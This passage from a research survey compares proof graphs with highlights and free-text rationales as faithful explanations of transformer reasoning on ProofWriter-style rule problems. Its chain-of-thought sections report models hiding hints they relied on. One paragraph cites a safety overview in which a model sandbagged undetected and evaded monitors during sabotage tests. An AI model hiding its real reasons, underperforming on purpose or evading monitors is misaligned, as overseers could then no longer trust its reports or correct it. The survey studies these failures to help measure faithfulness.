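| T5-11B | Closed world | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |
| T5-11B | Open world | 93.7 | 35.1 | 98.8 | 86.4 |
| T5-large | Closed world | 92.3 | 12.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 |
| T5-large | Open world | 98.9 | 24.4 | 96.5 | 82.3 |

The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy is widest for T5-large in the closed world. It is only slightly smaller in the open world, where All-At-Once answered almost every question correctly but got fewer than a quarter of the proofs right. At least 74% of the open-world questions had a right answer and a wrong proof. Under All-At-Once, T5-large also gave more right answers than T5-11B but fewer correct proofs.

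These models clearly did not need to write a correct proof to answer correctly. They may still have reasoned through the rules rather than guessed. A model could apply five rules internally but fail to write out all five steps because it had never seen such a long proof in training. Two other results fit this explanation. When T5-11B trained on questions up to depth 5, its All-At-Once proofs at that depth were 89.3% correct in the closed world. T5-large could evidently carry out single steps, since the Iterative method used it to build mostly correct proofs. Strict scoring also lowers the proof figures.

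However, a shortcut could produce the same gap. Every depth-5 question has a proof, so under the open-world assumption its answer is never "unknown". A model that answered "true" whenever many rules seemed relevant could do well on these questions without applying the rules. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is using hidden reasoning or this shortcut.

The comparison also favours the Iterative method somewhat. The questions in the depth-3 data stop at depth 3, but a few closed-world theories have conclusions as deep as 7. The Iterative version learns to derive everything that follows from a theory, so its training included some of these deeper conclusions, while All-At-Once learned only from the questions.

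### Asking the model about its own steps

An All-At-Once proof includes its intermediate conclusions, so Tafjord and colleagues could test each step separately. They asked the same model whether the step's conclusion held, giving it only the cited facts and rule as the theory. For the proof through R4, the first question would be whether Anna is a student, given only F3 and R4. The second would be whether she gets a discount, given R2, the conclusion that she is a student and the presumption that she is not employed.

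Nearly all of the model's correct proofs passed verification when it was trained on questions up to depth 5. A model trained only up to depth 3 did much worse on deeper questions. In the closed-world setting, it produced a correct proof for 69.9% of depth-4 questions and a proof that was both correct and verified for 66.7%. At depth 5 the figures were 27.4% and 13.8%, so about half of the correct proofs failed verification.

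The model was almost perfect at answering single-step questions, so when it failed, it had usually written a wrong intermediate conclusion. In Anna's case, it might connect F3, R4 and R2 correctly but write "Anna is young" where "Anna is a student" should be. The graph would have the right shape and cite the right sentences, but its steps wouldn't make sense.

The check is only partial when a proof uses negation as failure. Suppose the theory also contains "Anna is paid", but the model still outputs the proof through R4. The question about the last step includes neither this fact nor R3, so nothing in the model's input contradicts the assumption that Anna is not employed.

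Even a fully verified proof may be unfaithful. Like the stability index for ProofGrid, this method compares separate judgments by the same model. A model that answered "true" because the theory was long could still accept the step from F3 and R4 to "Anna is a student". The method can find steps that the model would reject, but it can't show that the model used the accepted steps to reach its answer.

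### Are Iterative proofs faithful by construction?

Tafjord and colleagues describe the Iterative proofs as faithful by definition because they consist of steps the model actually took. This is true of the sequence of conclusions. For example, the program's answer depended on "Anna gets a discount", which T5 generated after "Anna is a student". But a proof graph also shows each conclusion as coming from particular facts and a particular rule, and the guarantee is weaker for those links.

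In each round, T5 writes the new conclusion and then the sentences that support it. For example, one output in the paper is "The cow is rough" followed by the labels of a rule and a fact. Each step is therefore a small All-At-Once proof, and it is just as uncertain whether the model used the sentences it cites. Since T5 receives the entire theory each time, it could even have worked out the discount directly from F3, R4 and R2, without using the added sentence "Anna is a student".

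FaiRR avoids part of this problem because the model that writes the conclusion receives only the selected rule and facts. Two neural networks make that selection, and the graph does not show why they selected them.

Judging by the Iterative scores, the uncertainty about single steps matters in practice. At depth 5 in the closed world, T5-11B got 98.9% of answers right but only 87.8% of proofs. The program can answer such a question correctly only if T5 derives the right conclusion, so in about 11% of cases T5 derived it but gave a proof that matched none in the dataset. Suppose it derived Anna's discount but cited R3 instead of R2. The same output could result if T5 misapplied R3 and reached the right conclusion by luck, in which case the proof faithfully records its mistake, or if it applied R2 correctly but wrote the wrong label, in which case the proof misreports its reasoning.

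The graph shows even less when a step uses negation as failure, because T5 records only the conclusion that Anna is not employed, not how it reached that conclusion. Mistakes can also not show up in the proof. If T5 stopped too early, after "Anna is a student", the program would answer "false" to the question about the discount and give "None" as the proof.

### How a model can answer without a proof

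Zhang and colleagues' study of BERT, mentioned earlier for its criticism of RuleTaker's accuracy figures, shows in more detail what a model may use instead of a proof. BERT receives problems with 5 to 30 attributes, such as "happy" or "complicated", and up to four times as many rules, and it outputs only an answer. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the depth is at most 6.

With hand-constructed parameters, BERT's computation is much like a proof graph. The first layer processes the sentences, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions are already established. With 12 layers, this version solved every problem up to depth 10.

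Training produced a different solution. The researchers sampled 560,000 problems with each of two methods, one that picks the rules first and one that picks the answers first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three depths.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
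| Both kinds | Both kinds | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both kinds | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem helped, but a small change to one of the methods brought accuracy at depth 6 close to chance.

One cause was the number of rules. Among the rules-first problems with exactly 80 rules, the answer was "true" in 92.7%. Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the data in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The model trained on ordinary rules-first data scored 88.3% at depth 6 on these balanced problems, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the number of rules as a clue. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% at depth 6 on answers-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on ordinary data.

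To balance this clue, the researchers had to generate about 5.6 million problems and discard most of them. The number of facts and the average length of the rules are also clues, and combinations of clues are stronger. For one combination of values of all three, the answer was "true" 99.1% of the time. Balancing that combination would take at least 56 times as many problems as the original dataset, so removing the other clues in the same way would be impractical.

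A proof graph cannot represent these clues, because its nodes are facts, rules and assumptions, and "the theory has 80 rules" is none of these. If a model relied on such a clue, every graph it could output would be unfaithful, including the valid ones. The experiments do not establish that PRover or ProofWriter relied on the number of rules. Training on proofs may make this less likely, but it remains possible in a system that predicts the answer separately from the graph.

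### Changing the theory and watching the answer

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change something the proof cites and see whether the answer changes. For PRover and All-At-Once, the change has to be made in the theory rather than in the proof, since the answer can't depend on the proof.

The changed sentence should be one that every proof needs, such as R2. If the model still answers "true" without R2, its original answer did not depend on R2 in the way the graph suggests.

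Clark and colleagues tested RuleTaker by deleting a sentence needed to prove its answer and checking whether the answer changed. In 19% of cases, RuleTaker wrongly kept its answer. RuleTaker doesn't output proofs, but any valid proof of the original answer would have cited the deleted sentence, even though RuleTaker's answer didn't depend on it.

The other 81% are harder to interpret. Deleting R2 removes a necessary step, but it also shortens the theory, and a model that counts rules might change its answer for that reason. A better test would replace R2 with a rule of similar length and the same conclusion, such as "If someone is retired and not employed then they get a discount." The number of rules would stay the same, but Anna would no longer get the discount.

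In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used pairs of this kind to train small models on Zhang and colleagues' problems. To make a provable statement unprovable, their program removes rules or facts and adds others that keep the problem about as complex. To make an unprovable statement provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another with the same conclusion. Adding the new problems to the original rules-first data reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

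The models also learned to write step-by-step derivations. Each training example contained a direct answer and a derivation, and the model learned to produce each from the problem without access to the other. This is essentially PRover's arrangement, and it had a similar benefit. On answers-first problems with depths up to 6, learning to write derivations improved the direct answers of 8-layer models by about 19 percentage points on average. The near-identical pairs added about 7 points when the models also learned derivations, but made no clear difference otherwise. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that can't use shortcuts may have too little to learn from if it trains on answers alone.

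A similar test could examine single steps in the Iterative method. After T5 derives "Anna is a student", a researcher could leave that sentence out of the next input and see whether T5 still derives the discount. If it does, T5 can take both steps at once, which casts doubt on whether it used the intermediate conclusion shown in the graph.

### Looking for the proof inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of a proof in a model's internal calculations. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, using ProofWriter questions and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They examined the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of other parts. They tested whether a simple classifier could use the attention between the question and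 each sentence to predict which sentences the gold proof used and where they belonged in it.

To allow for what a classifier could find in any network, Hou and colleagues compared the result with that for an untrained model:

score = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Here F measures the classifier's accuracy with LLaMA's attention weights, and F₀ measures its accuracy with the untrained model's weights. A score of 0 means LLaMA's weights were no more informative than the untrained model's, and a score of 1 means the classifier was perfect.

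For depth-1 questions with four sentences in the theory, the score for identifying the relevant sentences was 0.45. With 24 sentences, the score was 0.09, but LLaMA still answered 86% of those questions correctly. The model may have tracked the relevant sentences in a way that these averaged weights do not show, or found the answers without using those sentences.

Given the relevant sentences, the classifier placed them in the proof much more accurately, scoring 0.93 for four sentences and 0.80 for 24. But the researchers kept only questions of depth 0 and 1. In a depth-1 proof, placing the sentences probably just means separating the facts from the rule, and the word "if" already identifies the rule. The scores are therefore weak evidence that LLaMA built anything like the two-step proof of Anna's discount.

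Finding information in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Hou and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an older model they had trained to find, for example, the third smallest of 16 numbers. Removing the 10% of its attention components that focused most on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced its accuracy. Removing 40% of those that focused on particular positions in the list had little effect. This is good evidence about the number task, but they did not repeat the experiment on ProofWriter.

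On ProofWriter, they instead negated a sentence that the proof did not need. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the score for placing sentences was low and rose by about 4% where it was high. The irrelevant change therefore did less harm to LLaMA's accuracy when its attention resembled the gold proof. The test does not show what would happen if they negated a sentence that the proof needed.

Small models trained on a single task have given clearer results. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) reverse-engineered a model trained to move through a tree in a symbolic task, and found that it climbs one level per layer. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT is similar, but this model learned the procedure from data. Vompa and Tammet found signs of the same kind of reasoning in their own models. They tested whether the vectors for a problem's words indicated which statements were provable,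 including intermediate ones not in the question. This information became clearer the more layers a model had. With enough layers, up to 128, direct answers were about as accurate as written-out derivations at the depths seen in training, but the derivations remained better on deeper problems.

These models write no steps when they answer directly, so the results suggest that a network can work through something like a proof internally. That makes the charitable explanation of ProofWriter's gap more believable. But Vompa and Tammet trained their models specifically to avoid shortcuts, on short artificial problems without negation, and they call their account an interpretation of the evidence. They also warn that a flexible enough analysis can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task.

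Work on larger models has so far been less specific. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, gave five open-weight models proofs in both English and logical notation. They looked for directions in the models' activations (the vectors computed at each layer) along which the two versions of a proof varied together. While a model wrote its reasoning, they then strengthened this shared part at one layer:

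h′ = h + λ‖h‖ · Ph / ‖Ph‖

Here h is the original activation, Ph is its part along the shared directions, and λ sets the strength of the change. On ProofWriter questions of depth 3, the change raised accuracy by 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 51.4% to 55.6% on closed-world questions, though putting three worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 66.4%.

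When Fang and colleagues changed the models' activations, the answers improved, so the link between the two is more than a correlation. But they found the directions for these changes by giving the models correct proofs and averaging the activations over each proof. The directions therefore capture a general tendency that helps with many problems, and they can't show whether a model that answers "true" about Anna's discount used R1, R4 or neither.

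## How do proof graphs differ from highlights and free-text rationales?

A model's proof graph may still be a better explanation than the alternatives, even if nobody can tell whether the model used R1 or R4. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks and sorts the explanations into three types. Highlights mark the words, phrases or sentences of the input that support an answer. Free-text explanations are prose with no restrictions on wording or content. Structured explanations, which include proof graphs, also use natural language, but within limits such as a fixed set of inference rules or a chain of separate facts.

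### One answer explained three ways

A model that answers "true" to the question about Anna's discount could explain its answer in any of these forms:

- Highlight: F3, R4 and R2 marked in the theory, with the other four sentences unmarked.
- Free text: "Anna is enrolled, so she is a student. Students without a job get a discount, and there is no sign that Anna has one."
- Proof graph: F3 → R4 → "Anna is a student" → R2 → "Anna gets a discount", with a second arrow into R2 from "Anna is not employed".

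The highlight marks the three sentences but doesn't show how they fit together. A reader can easily work that out here, but with five or six rules they would have to reconstruct the proof. A highlight is roughly a proof graph's nodes without its arrows. When PRover predicted the right nodes but the wrong arrows, its output would have been almost correct as a highlight.

The highlight also can't include "Anna is not employed", because the theory doesn't contain those words. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the same problem in a dataset of online comments labeled for personal attacks. The absence of offensive content justifies the label "no attack", but there is no text to highlight for it. Highlighting R3 as well would draw attention to employment, but the reader couldn't tell whether R3 was relevant because it applied or because it didn't.

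### A condition that disappears

The free-text explanation above covers everything the graph does. But the model could instead write "Anna is a student, and students get discounts", the earlier sentence that leaves out employment. That explanation would sound just as plausible if we added "Anna is paid" to the theory, even though Anna would no longer get the discount.

To give the same argument as a graph, the model has to name a rule. The theory has no rule that students get discounts, so a program that looks up each cited sentence would reject an invented one. If the model cites R2, the graph looks like this:

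F3 → R4 → "Anna is a student" → R2 → "Anna gets a discount"

R2 has two conditions but only one incoming arrow, so the step-by-step check described earlier would find no support for "not employed". If the model supplied the missing condition by assuming "Anna is not employed", the same check would reject that assumption once the theory contained "Anna is paid".

The program catches the error only because it compares the graph with the rule. A careful reader could also catch the omission in the prose, but would first have to decide whether "students get discounts" was a careless version of R2, a deliberate summary or general knowledge.

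| | Highlight | Free-text rationale | Proof graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Words or sentences from the input | Unrestricted prose | Cited facts and rules, assumptions, arrows and often intermediate conclusions |
| Does it show how the evidence leads to the conclusion? | No | It can, but it may skip steps | Yes, one rule at a time |
| What counts as an error? | Marking irrelevant text or missing relevant text | A false statement, a gap or a bad inference, though readers may disagree about which | A source that is not in the theory, an unmet condition, a wrong conclusion or an assumption that the theory disproves |
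| Can a program find the error? | Partly, by comparison with a person's highlight | Not reliably | Yes, if it can read the sentences as logic |
| Cost of annotation | Low, since people only mark text | Higher, since people have to write and check it | Almost none for generated theories, high for ordinary text |
| Tasks it covers | Those with the evidence in the input | Almost any | Those with explicit facts and rules |

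The cost of collecting explanations has affected the size of the datasets. Crowdworkers wrote free-text explanations for about 569,000 examples in e-SNLI, the largest such collection in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review. The second version of WorldTree, which explains school science questions with graphs of linked facts, has 5,100 examples, and experts had to write the explanations. RuleTaker avoids this expense because the formal reasoner that labels its questions can also produce the proofs.

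### Testing highlights by deleting text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with human highlights, on subjects from film reviews to clinical trials, and proposes standard scores for a model's highlights. One group of scores measures how closely the model's highlights match the human ones. Because an extra word rarely changes the meaning, these scores can give credit for partial overlap. For example, two highlighted passages count as a match if the words they share make up more than half of all the words they cover together.

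Agreement with people measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete text and see how the model's confidence changes:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full input, r is the highlight, x∖r is the input without the highlight, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. If the model relied on the highlighted text, deleting it should reduce m, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the highlight should barely change m, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

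Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 when it receives Anna's whole theory, 0.15 without F3, R4 and R2, and 0.90 with only those three sentences. Those sentences then have a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, both good scores.

Alternative proofs complicate the test. If the highlight contains only F3 and R4, the rest of the theory still proves the discount through R1 and R2. A model that reasons perfectly should therefore stay at 0.95 after the deletion, and comprehensiveness will be 0 even if the model had used R4. Wiegreffe and Marasović give a simpler example, a review that contains "great" twice but has only one instance highlighted. They conclude that a valid highlight need not be comprehensive, and that researchers ask for comprehensiveness because it makes faithfulness easier to measure.

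The two kinds of score can rank highlights differently. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights based on a model's attention weights with highlights from LIME, which repeatedly changes the input and records how the prediction changes. The attention highlights were more plausible, agreeing better with people (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness (0.13 against 0.19, averaged over deletions of 1% to 50% of the words).

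Deletion scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that detects when text has been removed from an input and changes the model's output only then. On the clinical trials dataset, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention highlights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. This kind of trick would not get an invalid proof past a complete check against the theory, because that check doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

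Another approach is to build the model so that it has to use the highlight. One part selects some of the text, and a second part receives only that selection to produce the answer. DeYoung and colleagues regard such highlights as inherently faithful. As with FaiRR, however, we know what text the second part received but not why the first part selected it.

### Why a reference text can't establish validity

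Free-text explanations, such as those in e-SNLI, are harder to score automatically. To build e-SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took pairs of sentences labeled "entailment" (the second follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral", and asked crowdworkers to explain the labels. In one pair labeled "contradiction", the first sentence describes an adult dressed in black holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

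The workers first highlighted the important words and then had to use at least half of them in the explanation. A program rejected copied sentences and very short answers. The researchers also replaced the 11% of explanations that followed an empty template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". In a sample of 1,000, the error rate was still 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

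Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to predict the label and explain it. They scored the explanations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with reference texts. The network scored 22.4, about the same as the 22.5 that crowdworkers scored when the researchers compared their explanations with one another. But the network labeled 80 of the first 100 test examples correctly, and the researchers judged only 35% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct.

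Suppose the reference text for Anna's discount is "Anna is enrolled, so she is a student, and she is not employed." If a model leaves out "not", every word in its output matches the reference, but the explanation is wrong. Another model outputs "Being young and curious makes Anna a student, and there is no sign that she has a job." This is a good explanation based on R1, but only a third of its words match the reference.

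Researchers have mostly checked free-text explanations by reading samples. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI typically pick 50 to 100 explanations at random and compare them with the model's by hand. Samples that small can have a margin of error of ten percentage points or more. A program can check a proof graph against the theory, which lists all the premises, but a free-text explanation that relies on common sense has no complete list to check against.

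Asking for explanations can still make shortcuts harder to use. Camburu and colleagues trained networks on only the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to determine the label. Such a network got 66 of 100 labels right by using clues in the wording, but got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

They also tried reversing the order, so that one network wrote the explanation and another predicted the label from the explanation alone. This resembles the Iterative version of ProofWriter, since the answer depends on the text that explains it. The best version wrote correct explanations in 64% of the cases they checked, and label accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 81.7%. However, the wording of an explanation usually reveals its label, and a network given only the human explanations predicted the label correctly 96.8% of the time. The first network could therefore have selected a label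 first and signalled it with a stock phrase, without using the reasons it wrote.

### Does written reasoning reveal what changed the answer?

The most common free-text rationale today is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers often test it by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Apart from random variation, the hint must have influenced these cases, so researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

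In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the reordering but wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

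Those models didn't have special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting such hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

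More recent results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers. Across 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters made little difference.

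DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge was more lenient. The last explanation is easy to believe given the results when he scored the same cases with a second method. That method counted any reasoning containing certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of cases with an acknowledgment under each method.

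| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| "The automated grader expects this" | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Almost every chain of thought that followed the professor mentioned him, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half presented his opinion as a reason for the answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless we know what the judge was looking for. Some newer designs are stricter about which cases they count. *CRoS* (2026), for example, uses open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

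Users may not receive the full reasoning either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning with the final response in 10,506 cases where models gave the hinted answer. Keywords related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the response in 55.4% of these cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 responses contained a keyword, although 93% of its reasoning did. Keyword matching misses paraphrases and can count words used for another purpose, but these errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The final response often looks more like an explanation than the reasoning does, but it seems to be less informative.

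OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a current flagship model, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The overview gives no percentages for these results, which come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do in such tests rather than how often its everyday explanations are misleading.

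### Is leaving out the hint the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave something out. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe part of what the model did.

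They first repeated the usual test on three small models, and at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought failed it. Then they applied other tests to the failures. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, so the text had mattered to the answer even though it omitted the hint. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and gave even higher figures for two of the three models.

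They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four samples mentions the hint, a selection of two has a 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 chance of including it. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples barely helped.

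Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many omissions come from compression. This is a reasonable reading of the professor hint, but it doesn't help users much, since they normally read one explanation rather than 16. The flat results for the other hints also suggest that explanations hardly ever mention some influences. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but think any notable amount of it is a risk where people rely on the reasoning. In their survey of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, which GPT-4o classified, 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on the written reasoning being faithful.

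Testing individual steps may allow a more useful comparison with proof graphs. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and measures the effect on the answer. One of its three tasks is PrOntoQA, whose problems use the kind of rules that a proof graph can represent. Young reports that steps had less and less influence on the answer over roughly the last 15% to 30% of a chain. If so, a model can write the end of a proof after its answer is largely fixed.

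### What free text can do that a graph can't

Free text is useful partly because it doesn't need a theory. The e-SNLI worker could say that a person holding a stick is not empty-handed, though no one would think to write that down as a rule. A proof graph would have to cite such a rule, and if the theory doesn't contain one, the proof is invalid, however obvious the step.

Prose can also express degrees of belief. "Anna probably doesn't have a job, because she is enrolled full-time, but the records are two years old" gives a reader a good idea of how far to trust the answer. In ProofWriter's graphs, "Anna is not employed" is either present or absent. Structured explanations can include degrees, as PCRLLM's do with numbers for frequency and confidence, but someone has to decide how to calculate them. Prose can explain negation as failure better than a graph usually does, as in "I'm assuming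 that Anna has no job, because the theory doesn't mention one." A reader who has never heard of the closed-world assumption can understand this and object to it.

Producing a well-formed graph can also be difficult for a model. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, asked GPT-4 whether an argument supported or opposed a belief and had it explain the answer with a graph of common-sense relations. With up to six examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered about 95% of the questions correctly, but at most 28% of its graphs met the structural requirements, such as being connected and free of cycles. A smaller model with special training reached 62%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

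However, the difference between the types is not always sharp. Even after Camburu and colleagues removed the empty templates, most e-SNLI explanations followed one of 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović see this as natural for the task. They recommend that researchers first study how people explain a task, then build any structure they find into the format instead of treating it as a fault.

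### A graph can be a rationalisation too

Free text is better than a proof graph at revealing influences from outside the theory, so the evidence against written reasoning doesn't automatically favour proof graphs. Suppose a prompt about Anna adds that a professor believes the answer is "true". A model could copy the professor's answer and then write a valid proof through R4. A proof graph can't include the professor's opinion, just as it can't include the number of rules in the theory. Free text could at least mention the professor, and in Young's experiments it usually did.

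The graph has the advantage if the professor believes the answer is "false". In prose, the model could give the sensible-sounding reason that Anna may well have a job and therefore doesn't qualify. In ProofWriter's format, it would have to answer "false" and give "None" as the proof, which means that the discount can't be proved. A program can refute that by finding the proof through R4. A model can rationalise any answer in prose, even one that has no valid proof because it doesn't follow from the theory.

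Proof graphs also make errors within an explanation easier to locate. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 two lines later without comment and gets the right answer. A reader who skims the text may miss this. In a proof graph, the step that uses 13 would need an arrow from a statement that the value is 13. The only statement available is that it is 16, so a program could identify the unsupported step, but not where the model got 13.

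Barez and colleagues want four things from written reasoning: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the reasoning should include every important cause, and the steps should be logically correct. A proof checker tests only the last. If it accepts the proof through R4, then it follows from the theory that Anna is owed the discount, whatever caused the model's answer. But we can't tell from the proof whether the model would give the same answer for another student if the professor disagreed.

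## Can proof graphs be used when the rules are incomplete or the text is ordinary prose?

A checker can confirm that Anna is owed the discount only because the theory contains every rule the proof needs. Most texts leave such rules out. If we delete R1 and R4, the theory still includes the fact that Anna is enrolled, but no rule connects being enrolled with being a student, so R2 can't apply. Under the closed-world assumption she then gets no discount, and under the open-world assumption the answer is unknown. The correct ProofWriter proof is "None" in both cases. Most people would still infer that Anna is a student, and someone writing an ordinary text would see no need to state R4.

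Some researchers try to identify what is missing. Others accept steps that no stated rule covers, or have a model translate the text into logic and use a solver to find the proof.

### Searching for a missing fact

Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of ProofWriter for single-fact abduction. The model receives a theory and a statement that the theory does not prove, and lists every fact that would make the statement provable if added to the theory on its own. The statement itself doesn't count, and if no single fact is enough, the correct output is "None".

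The task uses the open-world assumption, so R2 needs "Anna is not employed" as a stated fact. If we add that fact, keep all four rules, and delete F2 and F3, three facts would each complete a proof of the discount: "Anna is curious" (through R1), "Anna is enrolled" (through R4) and "Anna is a student". The model has to find all three. To create the correct lists for the dataset, a program generated every possible fact from a theory's small vocabulary, and a theorem prover tested each one.

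On theories from the depth-5 dataset, the model gave exactly the right set of facts for 93.5% of the questions. It found 98.7% of the facts that complete a proof of depth 1, but only 78.1% of those that complete a proof of depth 5.

The hand-written theories were harder. The model answered every birds question correctly, but its accuracy on the whole Birds-Electricity collection was 83.5%. The paper's main text mentions a fall to 62% on one set of electricity rules, whereas the lowest accuracy in its detailed results is 76.3%. Even the higher figures are less impressive than they look. The questions have an average of 0.24 missing facts each, so a model that always wrote "None" would be right on at least 76% of them.

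The method also supplies only facts, not rules. If R1 and R4 were missing and "Anna is not employed" were stated, it could propose "Anna is a student". That would complete Anna's proof but would not help prove the same thing about Ben if he were enrolled too. The proposal is only a hypothesis, since it would complete the proof whether or not it is true.

Tafjord and colleagues suggest that abduction could also make explicit any general knowledge missing from the theory that a model uses to answer a question. But when three facts would each complete the proof, abduction can't show which of them the model used, if any.

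### Steps that a person would accept

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that each step apply a stated rule. Its dataset, EntailmentBank, explains the answers to 1,840 school science questions. Each explanation is a tree whose steps combine sentences into a conclusion that "a person would typically infer". For example, one step combines the fact that a mirror is a reflective object with a sentence about light hitting reflective objects to give the conclusion that a mirror reflects light. In a sample of 100 steps, only about a third applied a specific rule found among the sentences.

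By this standard, "Anna is enrolled" could support "Anna is a student" without R4. But the guidelines asked annotators to include everything a young child would need to know, so a careful annotator would probably add "People who are enrolled are students" as a separate sentence. Annotators could write such sentences themselves when the collection of science facts lacked them. Annotation took about 20 minutes per tree and 600 hours in total.

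Dalvi and colleagues then trained T5-11B, the model ProofWriter uses, to write a whole tree at once. The table shows how often its tree fully matched the gold tree.

| Sentences the model received | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|
| Only those in the gold tree | 35.3% |
| Those plus irrelevant ones, 30 in all | 25.6% |
| 25 retrieved from the whole collection | 2.9% |

ProofWriter did far better on RuleTaker, but this model was trained on only 1,313 trees. In the hardest task, the retrieval step found only 66% of the necessary sentences on average, so the model could not build many of the trees in full.

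Matching a gold tree is also a stricter test here than on RuleTaker, because the same sentences can often support a conclusion in several ways. When people rated 50 trees from the easiest task, they judged 58% correct, compared with about 36% under automatic scoring.

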